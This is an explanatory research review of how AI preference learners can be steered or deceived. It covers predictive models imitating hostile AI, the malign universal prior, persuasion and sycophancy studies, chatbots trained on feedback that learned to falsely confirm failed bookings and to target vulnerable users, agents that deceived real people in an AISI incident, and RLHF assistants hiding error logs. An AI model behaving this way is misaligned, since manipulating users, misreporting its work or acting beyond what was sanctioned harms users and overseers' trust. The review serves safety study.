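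A forecaster can also imitate a hostile superintelligence before one exists, because it needs no examples of one in its data, only some probability that one exists or will exist. Asking for work beyond human ability raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictions of such systems should always appear before the systems themselves. This holds for users who keep asking for more than people can do, but not universally, because some conditions, such as a misspelled birthday card, make an AI author less likely. Hubinger and colleagues also see a problem for anyone hoping to use a forecaster to make AI safer, because its forecasts are dangerous if hostile AI is likely, and fairly safe only if hostile AI is unlikely, in which case the world was already safe.

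### Conditions meant to keep AI systems out

The obvious remedy is to ask the forecaster what people would write in a world without dangerous AI. But the user can't state as a fact that there is no dangerous AI, and has to supply observations that make this likely, as with the diamond in the vault.

An early date is one sort of evidence against a dangerous AI author, since a forecast of next month leaves little time for anyone to build such an AI. But if the request is ambitious, an early date also makes a human author less likely, because people have little time to do anything impressive.

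Developers could instead train the forecaster only on data from before AI became powerful, and ask it only about the period up to the present. The probability that matters is then the lower one that a forecaster would have given at that time. But a learner without the later data would know little about its user's present tastes. If developers keep the later data and ask about an imaginary past, the data will contradict that past. For example, data up to 2022 contains plenty of evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on it may treat a report of one as fiction or a forgery.

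Labelling every training document with its date and source would make such requests more precise, as long as developers never put false labels in the training data. Without labels, stating a date may have little effect. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected those dated after 2022 and accepted the same text with an earlier date. It could also reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

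Another approach is to describe a world in which AI development has stalled, because of a solar flare, a collapse in the supply of computer chips, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Nobody has to want these events, and the forecaster only has to find them plausible. The difficulty is that a hostile AI might already exist and be faking the evidence. Let $F$ be that hypothesis and $o$ the reported disaster. If the AI would fake exactly the report that the user asks about, then $P(o \mid F) = 1$ and

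$$P(F \mid o) = \frac{P(F)}{P(F) + P(o \mid \neg F)\,(1 - P(F))}.$$

If $P(F)$ is 1% and a disaster would otherwise have a 1% chance, the probability that the AI is behind the report is 50%. If the disaster would otherwise have a 0.1% chance, that probability rises to 91%. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think there is a lower limit on how improbable a condition can safely be, which depends on the forecaster's own probability that a hostile AI already exists. The user may not know that probability, or the one the forecaster assigns to the disaster.

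The floor depends heavily on whether the AI can predict which report to fake. It can't fake every report, because some contradict each other. If it were equally likely to choose any of 100 incompatible reports, $P(o \mid F)$ would be 0.01 and the 50% in the example would fall back to 1%. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the floor drops this way. A user who chose conditions unpredictably would presumably be safer than one who always used the same prompt.

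A user could ask for a forecast of a world whose AI systems are probably trustworthy, instead of one without AI. For example, the user could specify that every major laboratory has adopted a safer method of building AI. But the user would need to know of such a method, and could then use it directly. The main advantage of a forecast is that the user can specify conditions that are hard to arrange in reality, such as much closer cooperation between laboratories. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach works better as a backup than as the main defence.

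The most direct way to keep the forecaster from predicting AI output is to rely on evidence of human authorship. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the forecaster learns to predict only human writing, even though that writing often mentions AI. But if any AI text gets through, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data. Developers also can't control what general rule a model learns from a filtered dataset, and a capable AI could persuade people to write what it wants. Signed endorsements from named researchers, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest for telling real research from parody, have the same weakness, because an AI could deceive researchers into giving genuine signatures.

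Their remaining proposals change what the user asks for:

- **Machine-checkable proofs.** The user accepts only answers that software can verify. Very few useful answers have this form, and a forecast of a person's preferences does not.
- **Asking how to ask.** The user asks the model which conditions would be safe. Human progress on that narrower question is more plausible, but the user still needs a reason to think the answer comes from a predicted human.
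- **Many short forecasts.** The user splits a large task into parts and asks for each separately. If each forecast has a 0.1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, and the chances are independent, a thousand of them have a 63% chance of including at least one. The total risk is lower if the forecaster already knows whether such AI is likely, because the forecasts are then mostly all safe or all unsafe together.
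- **Asking for less.** The user makes requests gradually more ambitious and stops when the answers stop improving. Asking for more than the model can do adds risk and gains nothing.

Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can safely get a model to do anything a group of highly capable people could do in about five years. Most forecasts of a user's preferences are well within that limit, so they are an easier case than the research tasks the proposals were designed for.

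### What changes when AI writes much of the text?

The 1% in the Bayes example combines two quantities, the probability that any AI wrote the text and the probability that an AI author has aims of its own:

$$P(H) = P(\text{AI author}) \times P(\text{own aims} \mid \text{AI author}).$$

Suppose one in 50 AI authors has its own aims, counting those that serve an advertiser. If AI writes 5% of the relevant text, $P(H)$ is 0.1%, and the condition from the example raises it to 2%. If AI writes half of the text, $P(H)$ is 1%, and the same condition raises it to 17%. So more AI-written text makes every ambitious condition riskier, even if the share of AI authors with their own aims stays the same.

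This formula depends on the text that the learner's forecaster treats as evidence about the user, so an estimate of how much of the web is AI-written would not be enough to fill it in. Even a large number of AI-written web pages would matter little to a forecaster that reads only its user's messages. But if the user lets an assistant draft every message, most of the evidence may be AI-written even if most of the web is written by humans. The second term, the proportion of AI authors with aims of their own, can't be inferred from the share of AI text.

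Filtering becomes harder too. If half the text is AI-written and a filter removes 90% of the AI text and none of the human text, AI still accounts for 9% of what remains. Old archives contain less AI writing but are out of date. For preference learning, the better source is probably a record of how the user responded, such as a rating given in person, collected so that no assistant could have filled it in.

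The user's assistant might also run on the same model as the forecaster, which would then be predicting itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that almost any prediction would then be correct, because the model's prediction is also the output it is trying to predict. They expect developers to fix this problem anyway, since it makes a model useless. They see no similar commercial pressure to stop a model from predicting other AI systems, whose output may be very useful.

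### Forecasts shaped by imagined simulators

A more speculative version of the argument involves no AI in the real world at all. It begins with the *universal prior*, an idealised rule for predicting any sequence of data. The rule considers every possible computer program and gives a program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

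$$U(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

To predict what comes next, the rule drops every program that has been wrong and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. No computer can do this exactly, but theorists use it as a model of perfect prediction.

Christiano argued in 2016 that this ideal predictor might be "malign". Some very short programs compute entire universes. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a few fixed rules. Such a universe might run long enough for intelligent beings to evolve inside it. The program must also specify which part of the universe to read out as its prediction, perhaps one cell sampled at regular intervals. If the beings worked this out, they could control that cell and make it match the data that a predictor elsewhere is receiving,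 so that their program never makes a mistake and keeps its weight. Then, when an important decision depended on the prediction, they could output a false one that serves their own aims.

The simulators' program competes with the true explanation of the data, which is the laws of physics plus a description of where the real camera is. Picking out one camera in a universe takes many bits. If the simulators' program were 10 bits shorter, it would have about 1,000 times the weight, and no observation before the deception could distinguish the two. Christiano later retold the argument as a story in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A very old civilisation discovers that its own physics is suspiciously simple, and uses a tiny part of its resources to influence whoever might be computing it. It builds huge numbers of cameras and arranges matter in star-sized clumps,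 and never finds out whether any of it worked. Even if only one such civilisation in a hundred tried this, that rarity would add only about 7 bits to the length of the simulators' program.

*Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a collection of research notes, proposes the name *metacosmology* for the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life, what that life wants and what resources it has. Kosoy argues that a superintelligent AI's knowledge of metacosmology determines how much potential simulators can influence it. An "atheist prior" that excluded simulation hypotheses might protect the AI, though she thinks it could be very difficult to build.

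In preference learning, the simulators would target the forecast of the user's approval. The rare consultations in Christiano's earlier scheme would give little protection. If the learner consults the real user on one decision in 100,000, a single false forecast has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being checked, and the program that made it keeps its weight if no check occurs. Simulators would have no reason to target laptops, but they might target a learner that made irreversible decisions for a government.

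### Would a real forecaster reason like this?

In the discussion of Christiano's story, a critic objects that the simulators could not target the program's output, because nothing inside their universe shows which part of it the program reads out. Even in a small example where they know everything else, there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules. Christiano replies that the simulators can ignore most of these rules, which produce rubbish or lie beyond their control, and try to influence many of the others at once. Their chance of influencing the right one only has to exceed the chance of randomly picking out one particular camera on Earth, which is also extremely small.

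The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty. The simulators could influence an ideal predictor that used the universal prior, but they are part of a computable universe, so they can't compute that prior and wouldn't understand it well enough. A practical approximation would be possible for them to study but not to influence, because anyone who designs a practical predictor will favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe, including irrelevant galaxies, is very slow. One reader answered that manipulation doesn't need an exact model, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how officials will choose whom to trust without building a copy of the government.

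*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former sceptic, explains why even ideal reasoning might go wrong here. The universal prior treats the predictor as standing outside the world it predicts, so it doesn't favour explanations in which the data come from a sensor attached to a reasoning machine over those in which they come from a random spot inside a star. Explanations involving simulators who care only about decision-makers can specify that detail with almost no added complexity. The essay still lists many conditions that the simulators must meet: a simple universe, life that evolves fairly early, a strong wish to influence other universes and enough computing power to do it. The essay's guess is that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

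In the comments on that essay, one reader defends predictors that consider only programs below a fixed length and running time. A theorem limits such a predictor's total excess error to roughly the length, in bits, of the best program it considers. Another reader objects that the theorem doesn't restrict when the errors happen. If the best program is 500 bits long, a forecast that gives the true outcome a one-in-a-million chance adds only about 20 bits toward that limit, yet an important decision could depend on that forecast.

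Another possible defence is refusing to give in to simulators, which Kosoy says people who study metacosmology would need to commit to. But this defence requires making a decision, whereas a forecaster only predicts. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a pure predictor could learn to resist blackmail without becoming more like an agent, which they want to avoid.

These arguments concern idealised predictors, and neural networks may work differently. Considering whether its data is simulated doesn't improve a network's score in training, so Hubinger and colleagues think a network might never devote any capacity to it. They are less confident about a network that learned a very general method of searching for explanations, because the candidates would then include simulations. This depends on whether the network models its data as coming from a particular physical process, such as the collection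 of web pages, or from any source that would fit. Conditioning can't settle the question, because simulators could produce any observation that a user conditions on, and conditioning on earlier dates doesn't help either. Hubinger and colleagues think we would probably need tools for inspecting what a network has learned to be confident about the answer.

The laptop review example doesn't depend on the argument about simulators. A forecaster can predict a sales pitch from the user's assistant without any theory of other universes, as long as its data contain enough reviews written by assistants.

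## What have experiments shown about AI systems steering people?

Researchers have tested most of the steps by which an outside AI could influence a learner's conclusions, but usually one at a time. Persuasion studies have involved thousands of people, but much of the evidence on systems that learn to influence their raters comes from simulations.

### Persuading people in conversation

An outside AI has to change a user's mind before it can steer a learner through that user. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade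 them. Afterward, they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them came back for two coaching sessions. In these, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

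| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. A learner that has to choose between two options would be more affected by such reversals than by a small change in how strongly someone holds an opinion.

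The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, but no less persuasive either. Limiting an outside AI's output would therefore reduce its influence but not eliminate it.

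The same limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A learner therefore can't find out whether a user's new opinion rests on false claims just by asking the user.

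People sometimes change their opinions without changing what they do, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a fundraiser. A learner that gave more weight to people's spending than to their words would still have recorded a preference that a ten-minute conversation had produced.

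When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither group's effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. So a learner that collects a judgement straight after a persuasive conversation may record a preference that mostly fades within a year. The follow-up came too late to show how much of the effect would remain after the purchasing assistant's 30-day wait, and waiting helps less if the seller's AI keeps sending messages.

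These experiments test the persuasion route, $m \to b \to j$, up to the user's judgement. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas an outside AI would often have to compete for a user's attention.

### Flattery and the ratings it earns

An AI's replies can also distort the user's rating of the AI itself. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. They gave 11 widely used models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than humans did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

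Three experiments tested how flattering AI replies affected 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants also rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality.

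A flattering reply changes $b$, the user's belief about the dispute, and raises $j$, the rating of the reply. A learner that treats the rating as a measure of what users want will infer that they want more flattery. Some may, and wanting comfort after an argument is reasonable. But participants often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "honest", which suggests they valued it partly because they mistook it for an impartial adviser.

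Telling people that they are reading an AI's words doesn't seem to protect them much from its flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed participants AI-written replies about a dispute, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the writer less, but flattery affected their view of the dispute about as much as it did for the others.

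The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Part of the 25% difference may therefore come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. The experiments test $o \to b \to j$ for a learner's own replies. The flattery did not benefit a seller or any other outside party.

### Systems that learn to influence their raters

Cheng and colleagues set up their AI to flatter or criticise. Earlier researchers used simulations to study whether a system would learn to influence its users through training alone.

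The first of these studies, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argued that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to shift its users' tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. It proposed using records of past behaviour to model how users' tastes change, then using that model to estimate a recommender's influence before release.

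Its successor, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), compared simulated recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users' tastes, scoring their recommendations against three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used for scoring | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at each moment, after the recommender's influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
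| Users' original tastes | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes users would have had with random recommendations | -1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current satisfaction would prefer the recommender without the penalty, although it did far worse by users' original tastes.

Those figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. The penalty also worked when the recommender had to learn from data how users change, but the learned model was much less accurate for the recommender trained without the penalty. It estimated that recommender's score on the last measure as 1.48, when the true score was -1.83. Its estimate for the recommender with the penalty was 4.41, close to the true 4.43. The model still ranked the two correctly, but a developer who looked only at the first estimate would have thought that the manipulative recommender was doing some good. The users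 in these simulations follow equations, so the results show that the incentive exists but not how far a recommender can move real people's tastes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced similar behaviour in chatbots. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings.

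In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The false confirmation corrupts the observation channel, $s \to o$, while the remark about the weather is persuasion.

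In one version of the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot still learned to recognise these users from details about their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Average ratings would not reveal this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave the trained chatbot about the same scores as the original. An auditor who read 100 conversations at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

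Adding ordinary safety examples didn't solve the problem, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly think the problem was gone.

The biggest weakness of this experiment is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They call one of their settings unrealistic, but argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. Cheng and colleagues' later results support part of that assumption, since real people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Models of up to 27 billion parameters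 from another family learned similar behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but all the models they trained are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model might have stronger safety training, or be better at finding vulnerable users.

### Agents that act on people without permission

In those simulations, the chatbot manipulated users because training rewarded it for doing so. AI agents have also tried to deceive real people without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

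In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a person into approving a harmful change to software. The person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Other attempts targeted AI systems instead of people. The agents were trying to complete the test and seem to have treated other people's approval as an obstacle. A learner that took such approval as evidence of what a person wants would be exposed to the same kind of attempt.

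The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards, and faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident shows that an agent can attempt the persuasion route, $m \to b \to j$, without being told to, but not how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

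### How closely do simulated users match real ones?

Changing a user's mind steers the learner only if the forecaster detects the change. Several research groups have tested how well language models predict individuals, often by building a "digital twin", a model meant to answer new questions as a particular person would.

The results look good or bad depending on the measure. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked more than 2,000 people over 500 questions, and repeated some later to see how consistently people answer. They considered the data promising for predicting individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 0.72 for digital twins of 2,058 Americans, or 0.88 after adjusting for how often people contradict their own earlier answers.

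*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported much less encouraging results. It gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the resulting digital twin with the person on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal information, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real person's. They also tended to stereotype people and portray them as too rational.

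These findings are compatible, because a forecaster can be right most of the time without using any information about the individual. If 80% of shoppers prefer free delivery to fast delivery, a forecaster that predicts "free" for everybody is 80% accurate but can't identify any of the shoppers who prefer fast delivery. Correlation measures whether the forecaster can distinguish between people, which a preference learner needs to do.

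A weak forecaster may also give some accidental protection against persuasion. Let $\Delta j$ be the change in a user's judgement and $\Delta\hat{j}$ the resulting change in the forecast. If the forecaster responds to a change in one person as it responds to differences between people, then

$$\Delta \hat{j} = \lambda\,\Delta j, \qquad \lambda = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\hat{j}}}{\sigma_j},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and real judgements and each $\sigma$ measures how widely they vary. With $r = 0.20$ and equal variation, a 13-point change in the user's opinion would move the forecast by only 2.6 points. This is a rough illustration, and the forecast would move further if the user told their assistant about the new opinion. A forecaster that mostly predicts the average person also gives an outside AI a different target, since planted text that changes the forecast for one user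 may change it for many others.

Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. An index from 0 to 100 measured how similar the models were to people in conversation style, reactions to errors, task success and ratings. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The models were too cooperative and tended to work around the assistant's mistakes instead of complaining. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the rating scale.

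A forecaster that added the same amount to every rating wouldn't change the learner's choices, because the options would stay in the same order. Forgiving mistakes is more dangerous because it favours options that fail over options that work. More capable models weren't reliably better at matching people's ratings. Of the 16 models in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, came closest despite a poor score on the overall index. Even its ratings were off by an average of about 22% of the scale, compared with about 3% between groups of people.

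*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. An assistant's measured success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

The training that turns a language model into a helpful chatbot may make these problems worse. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a 2026 benchmark in which this training made models match human behaviour less closely, and in which describing a person to a chatbot didn't improve its predictions of that individual. An ordinary chatbot could therefore be a worse forecaster than the model it was built from.

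### Swaying AI judges with text

The shopping experiments described earlier suggest that an outside AI may be able to sway the forecaster directly with planted text. Simulations by Williams and colleagues show that training can also produce manipulation that gets past an AI judge meant to catch it.

Researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the chatbot's conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a general instruction to identify harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking.

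When the judge filtered the training data, it removed open encouragement of drug use or violence but often missed subtler manipulation, which still earned good ratings. The chatbot could therefore learn manipulation that the judge missed, without being told to evade it. Recognising harm wasn't always enough either, because the chatbot could learn from borderline conversations that the judge had allowed and then behave worse than in any of them.

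The simulated users were also AI judges. Each thumbs-up was a language model's prediction of what a certain kind of person would do, so in the notation used earlier, the chatbot learned to raise $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[j \mid a]$, with no real $j$ to compare it with. This is good evidence that training can exploit a forecaster of human approval, but much weaker evidence about whether real people would have approved of the same text, especially given how agreeable simulated users are.

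### Testing the whole chain

None of these experiments tests the full chain, in which one AI steers a second AI's forecast of a real user and so changes the preferences the second AI infers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' work, no assistant learned from the participants' opinions. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from ratings, but its users were simulated and the chatbot served no outside party.

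A direct test could use a shopping assistant and two pairs of headphones, A and B. Volunteers would try both and rate them before any contact with a seller. The assistant would then forecast how each volunteer would rate each pair after 30 days of use, and order the pair with the higher forecast. Before the forecast, the researchers would assign volunteers at random to five groups:

1. There is no outside AI.
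2. An AI answers the volunteer's questions about both pairs accurately, with no instruction to sell either.
3. An AI tries to persuade the volunteer to prefer B.
4. An AI removes complaints about B from the reviews that the volunteer reads.
5. An AI writes text about B that only the forecaster reads.

The researchers would record the forecasts, the assistant's choices and the volunteers' ratings. If the text in group 5 raised the forecast for B but left the volunteers' ratings unchanged, it would have deceived only the forecaster. If both rose in group 3, dividing the rise in the forecast by the rise in the ratings would show how much of the persuasion reached the learner.

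The test would need roughly 1,950 people across five groups, fewer than took part in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Each group would need about 390 people to give the test an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual level of statistical significance, a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the assistant chose B.

Several months after the outside AI stopped, the researchers could offer everyone a free exchange. If volunteers in group 3 who had received B swapped it for A much more often than those in group 2, the assistant had probably acted on a preference that depended on the seller's continued influence. If they kept B just as often, the case for calling it manipulation would be weaker, though some might have got used to those headphones.

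## Does training conditioned on the user's beliefs reduce the exposure?

A five-star rating can mean that a user likes what a product does, or that they wrongly believe it does something else. A learner with information about the user's beliefs could distinguish these cases, which would help against an outside AI that works by spreading false beliefs. *Belief-conditioned training* means training that takes those beliefs into account, though the phrase is descriptive and not an established term. Developers can correct a rating for what the user believed when giving it, or ask for the rating later, once the user has seen what happened.

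### Rating work that the user can't fully see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF teaches an AI system when evaluators see only part of what it does. In one example, an assistant installs software and the user judges its work from a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the assistant can run the command in a way that discards the message. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

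Let $G(s)$ be the real value of what happened, and $B(s' \mid o)$ the probability that the user gives to $s'$ after seeing $o$. The user's estimate of the value is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the user saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and optimises it as though it were $G$.

Suppose a visible installation failure is worth -5 to the user, a hidden failure -6 and a skipped installation 0 (the numbers are invented). A user who thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability $p$ rates the empty log at $-6p$ and a visible error at -5. Hiding the error gets the better rating whenever $p$ is below 5/6, so even a user who is 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure will teach the assistant to hide failures. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion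 their theory predicted.

They describe the gap between appearance and reality with an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the user, for example because it hides an error message. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but actually performs worse. For example, successfully installing some packages leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious user may think the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long, detailed logs that the user would prefer not to read.

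Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that looks best to the user but isn't, that policy must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited and that the same state always produces the same observation.

An outside AI could cause either failure in a user's assistant. If it assures the user that empty logs are normal, it lowers $p$ and makes hiding errors advantageous. If a competitor's AI spreads rumours that the assistant is lazy, the assistant learns to waste the user's time proving otherwise. The theory doesn't directly cover these cases, because it assumes that what the user sees depends only on the state of the world. For example, Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude an AI that manages somebody's assets and falsely reports that they are growing.

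### Correcting a rating for a false belief

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting ratings with an explicit model of the evaluator's beliefs. They return to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the learner knows that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the object, their praise is good evidence that they like grasping, but no evidence that they like a hand in front of the camera.

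The 2024 theory represented a belief as a probability for every possible history of the world. Lang and Forré think this unrealistic and assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or secure. Let $\lambda_i(x)$ be how strongly an outcome $x$ really has feature $i$, $\epsilon_i(o)$ how strongly a user who sees $o$ believes the feature is present, and $R_i$ how much the user values it. The real value of the outcome and the user's rating are then

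$$G(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i(x)\,R_i, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i.$$

Both sums use the same $R$, so a learner can work out $R$ from the ratings and the believed features, then combine it with the real features to find what an outcome is really worth. To do this, the learner has to know in advance the *belief model*, which consists of the list of features, their real strengths, their believed strengths and any known restrictions on $R$.

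Suppose a user values a waterproof jacket at 4 and a bright colour at 1, and has rated two jackets (the numbers are again invented).

| Jacket | Real features | Features the user believes it has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Waterproof | Waterproof | 4 |
| Bright | Bright | Bright and waterproof | 5 |

A learner that matches the ratings to the real features concludes that $R_{\text{waterproof}} = 4$ and $R_{\text{bright}} = 5$, so the user seems to care more about colour than about staying dry. A learner that uses the believed features instead solves

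$$R_{\text{waterproof}} = 4, \qquad R_{\text{waterproof}} + R_{\text{bright}} = 5,$$

and correctly finds that $R_{\text{bright}} = 1$. Most of the bright jacket's high rating came from a false belief. The two learners would go on to buy different things. Given a choice between a plain waterproof jacket and a bright one that leaks, the first learner values the bright one more, by 5 to 4, and the second values the waterproof one more, by 4 to 1.

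### When different values fit the same ratings

Knowing the user's beliefs isn't always enough. If the user had rated only jackets they believed were both bright and waterproof, the ratings would show that the two features are worth 5 together but not how much each is worth. Brightness could be worth 4 and waterproofing 1, or the reverse.

To describe this in general, let $E$ be the table of believed features, with one row for each thing the user has rated, $\Lambda$ the table of real features for every possible outcome, and $V$ the set of values that the learner considers possible. Changing the user's values by $R'$ leaves every rating the same if $ER' = 0$. The uncertainty that remains about real value, which Lang and Forré call the *ambiguity*, is

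$$\{\Lambda R' : R' \in V,\; ER' = 0\}.$$

If this set contains only zero, the belief model is *complete* and the ratings determine the real value of every outcome. The model is guaranteed to be complete if the real features of each possible outcome equal some weighted sum of the believed features in the examples. The user can be wrong about many of the examples, as long as their beliefs vary enough.

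Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who rates computer code. One sample contains a security vulnerability, but the person misses it and doesn't believe any other sample has one. Their ratings therefore provide no evidence of how they feel about vulnerabilities, and a learner could just as well conclude that the person likes them. Adding a single sample in which the person notices a vulnerability solves the problem, even though they still miss the first one.

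Restrictions on the user's possible values can also make up for missing examples. In a simplified example about stories for a child, four ratings are enough to work out how much she values each of four features. Three are enough if the learner already knows that her liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

Lang and colleagues earlier tested this kind of correction on four simulated versions of the software installation task. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. A learner that knew exactly what the simulated user believed found it in three, although in one of these the theory allowed other answers and they attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the learner couldn't tell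 from the feedback that the user disliked the suppression.

They also construct a case in which some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the user's beliefs. A learner that corrects for beliefs therefore also has to act cautiously when several sets of values fit the feedback.

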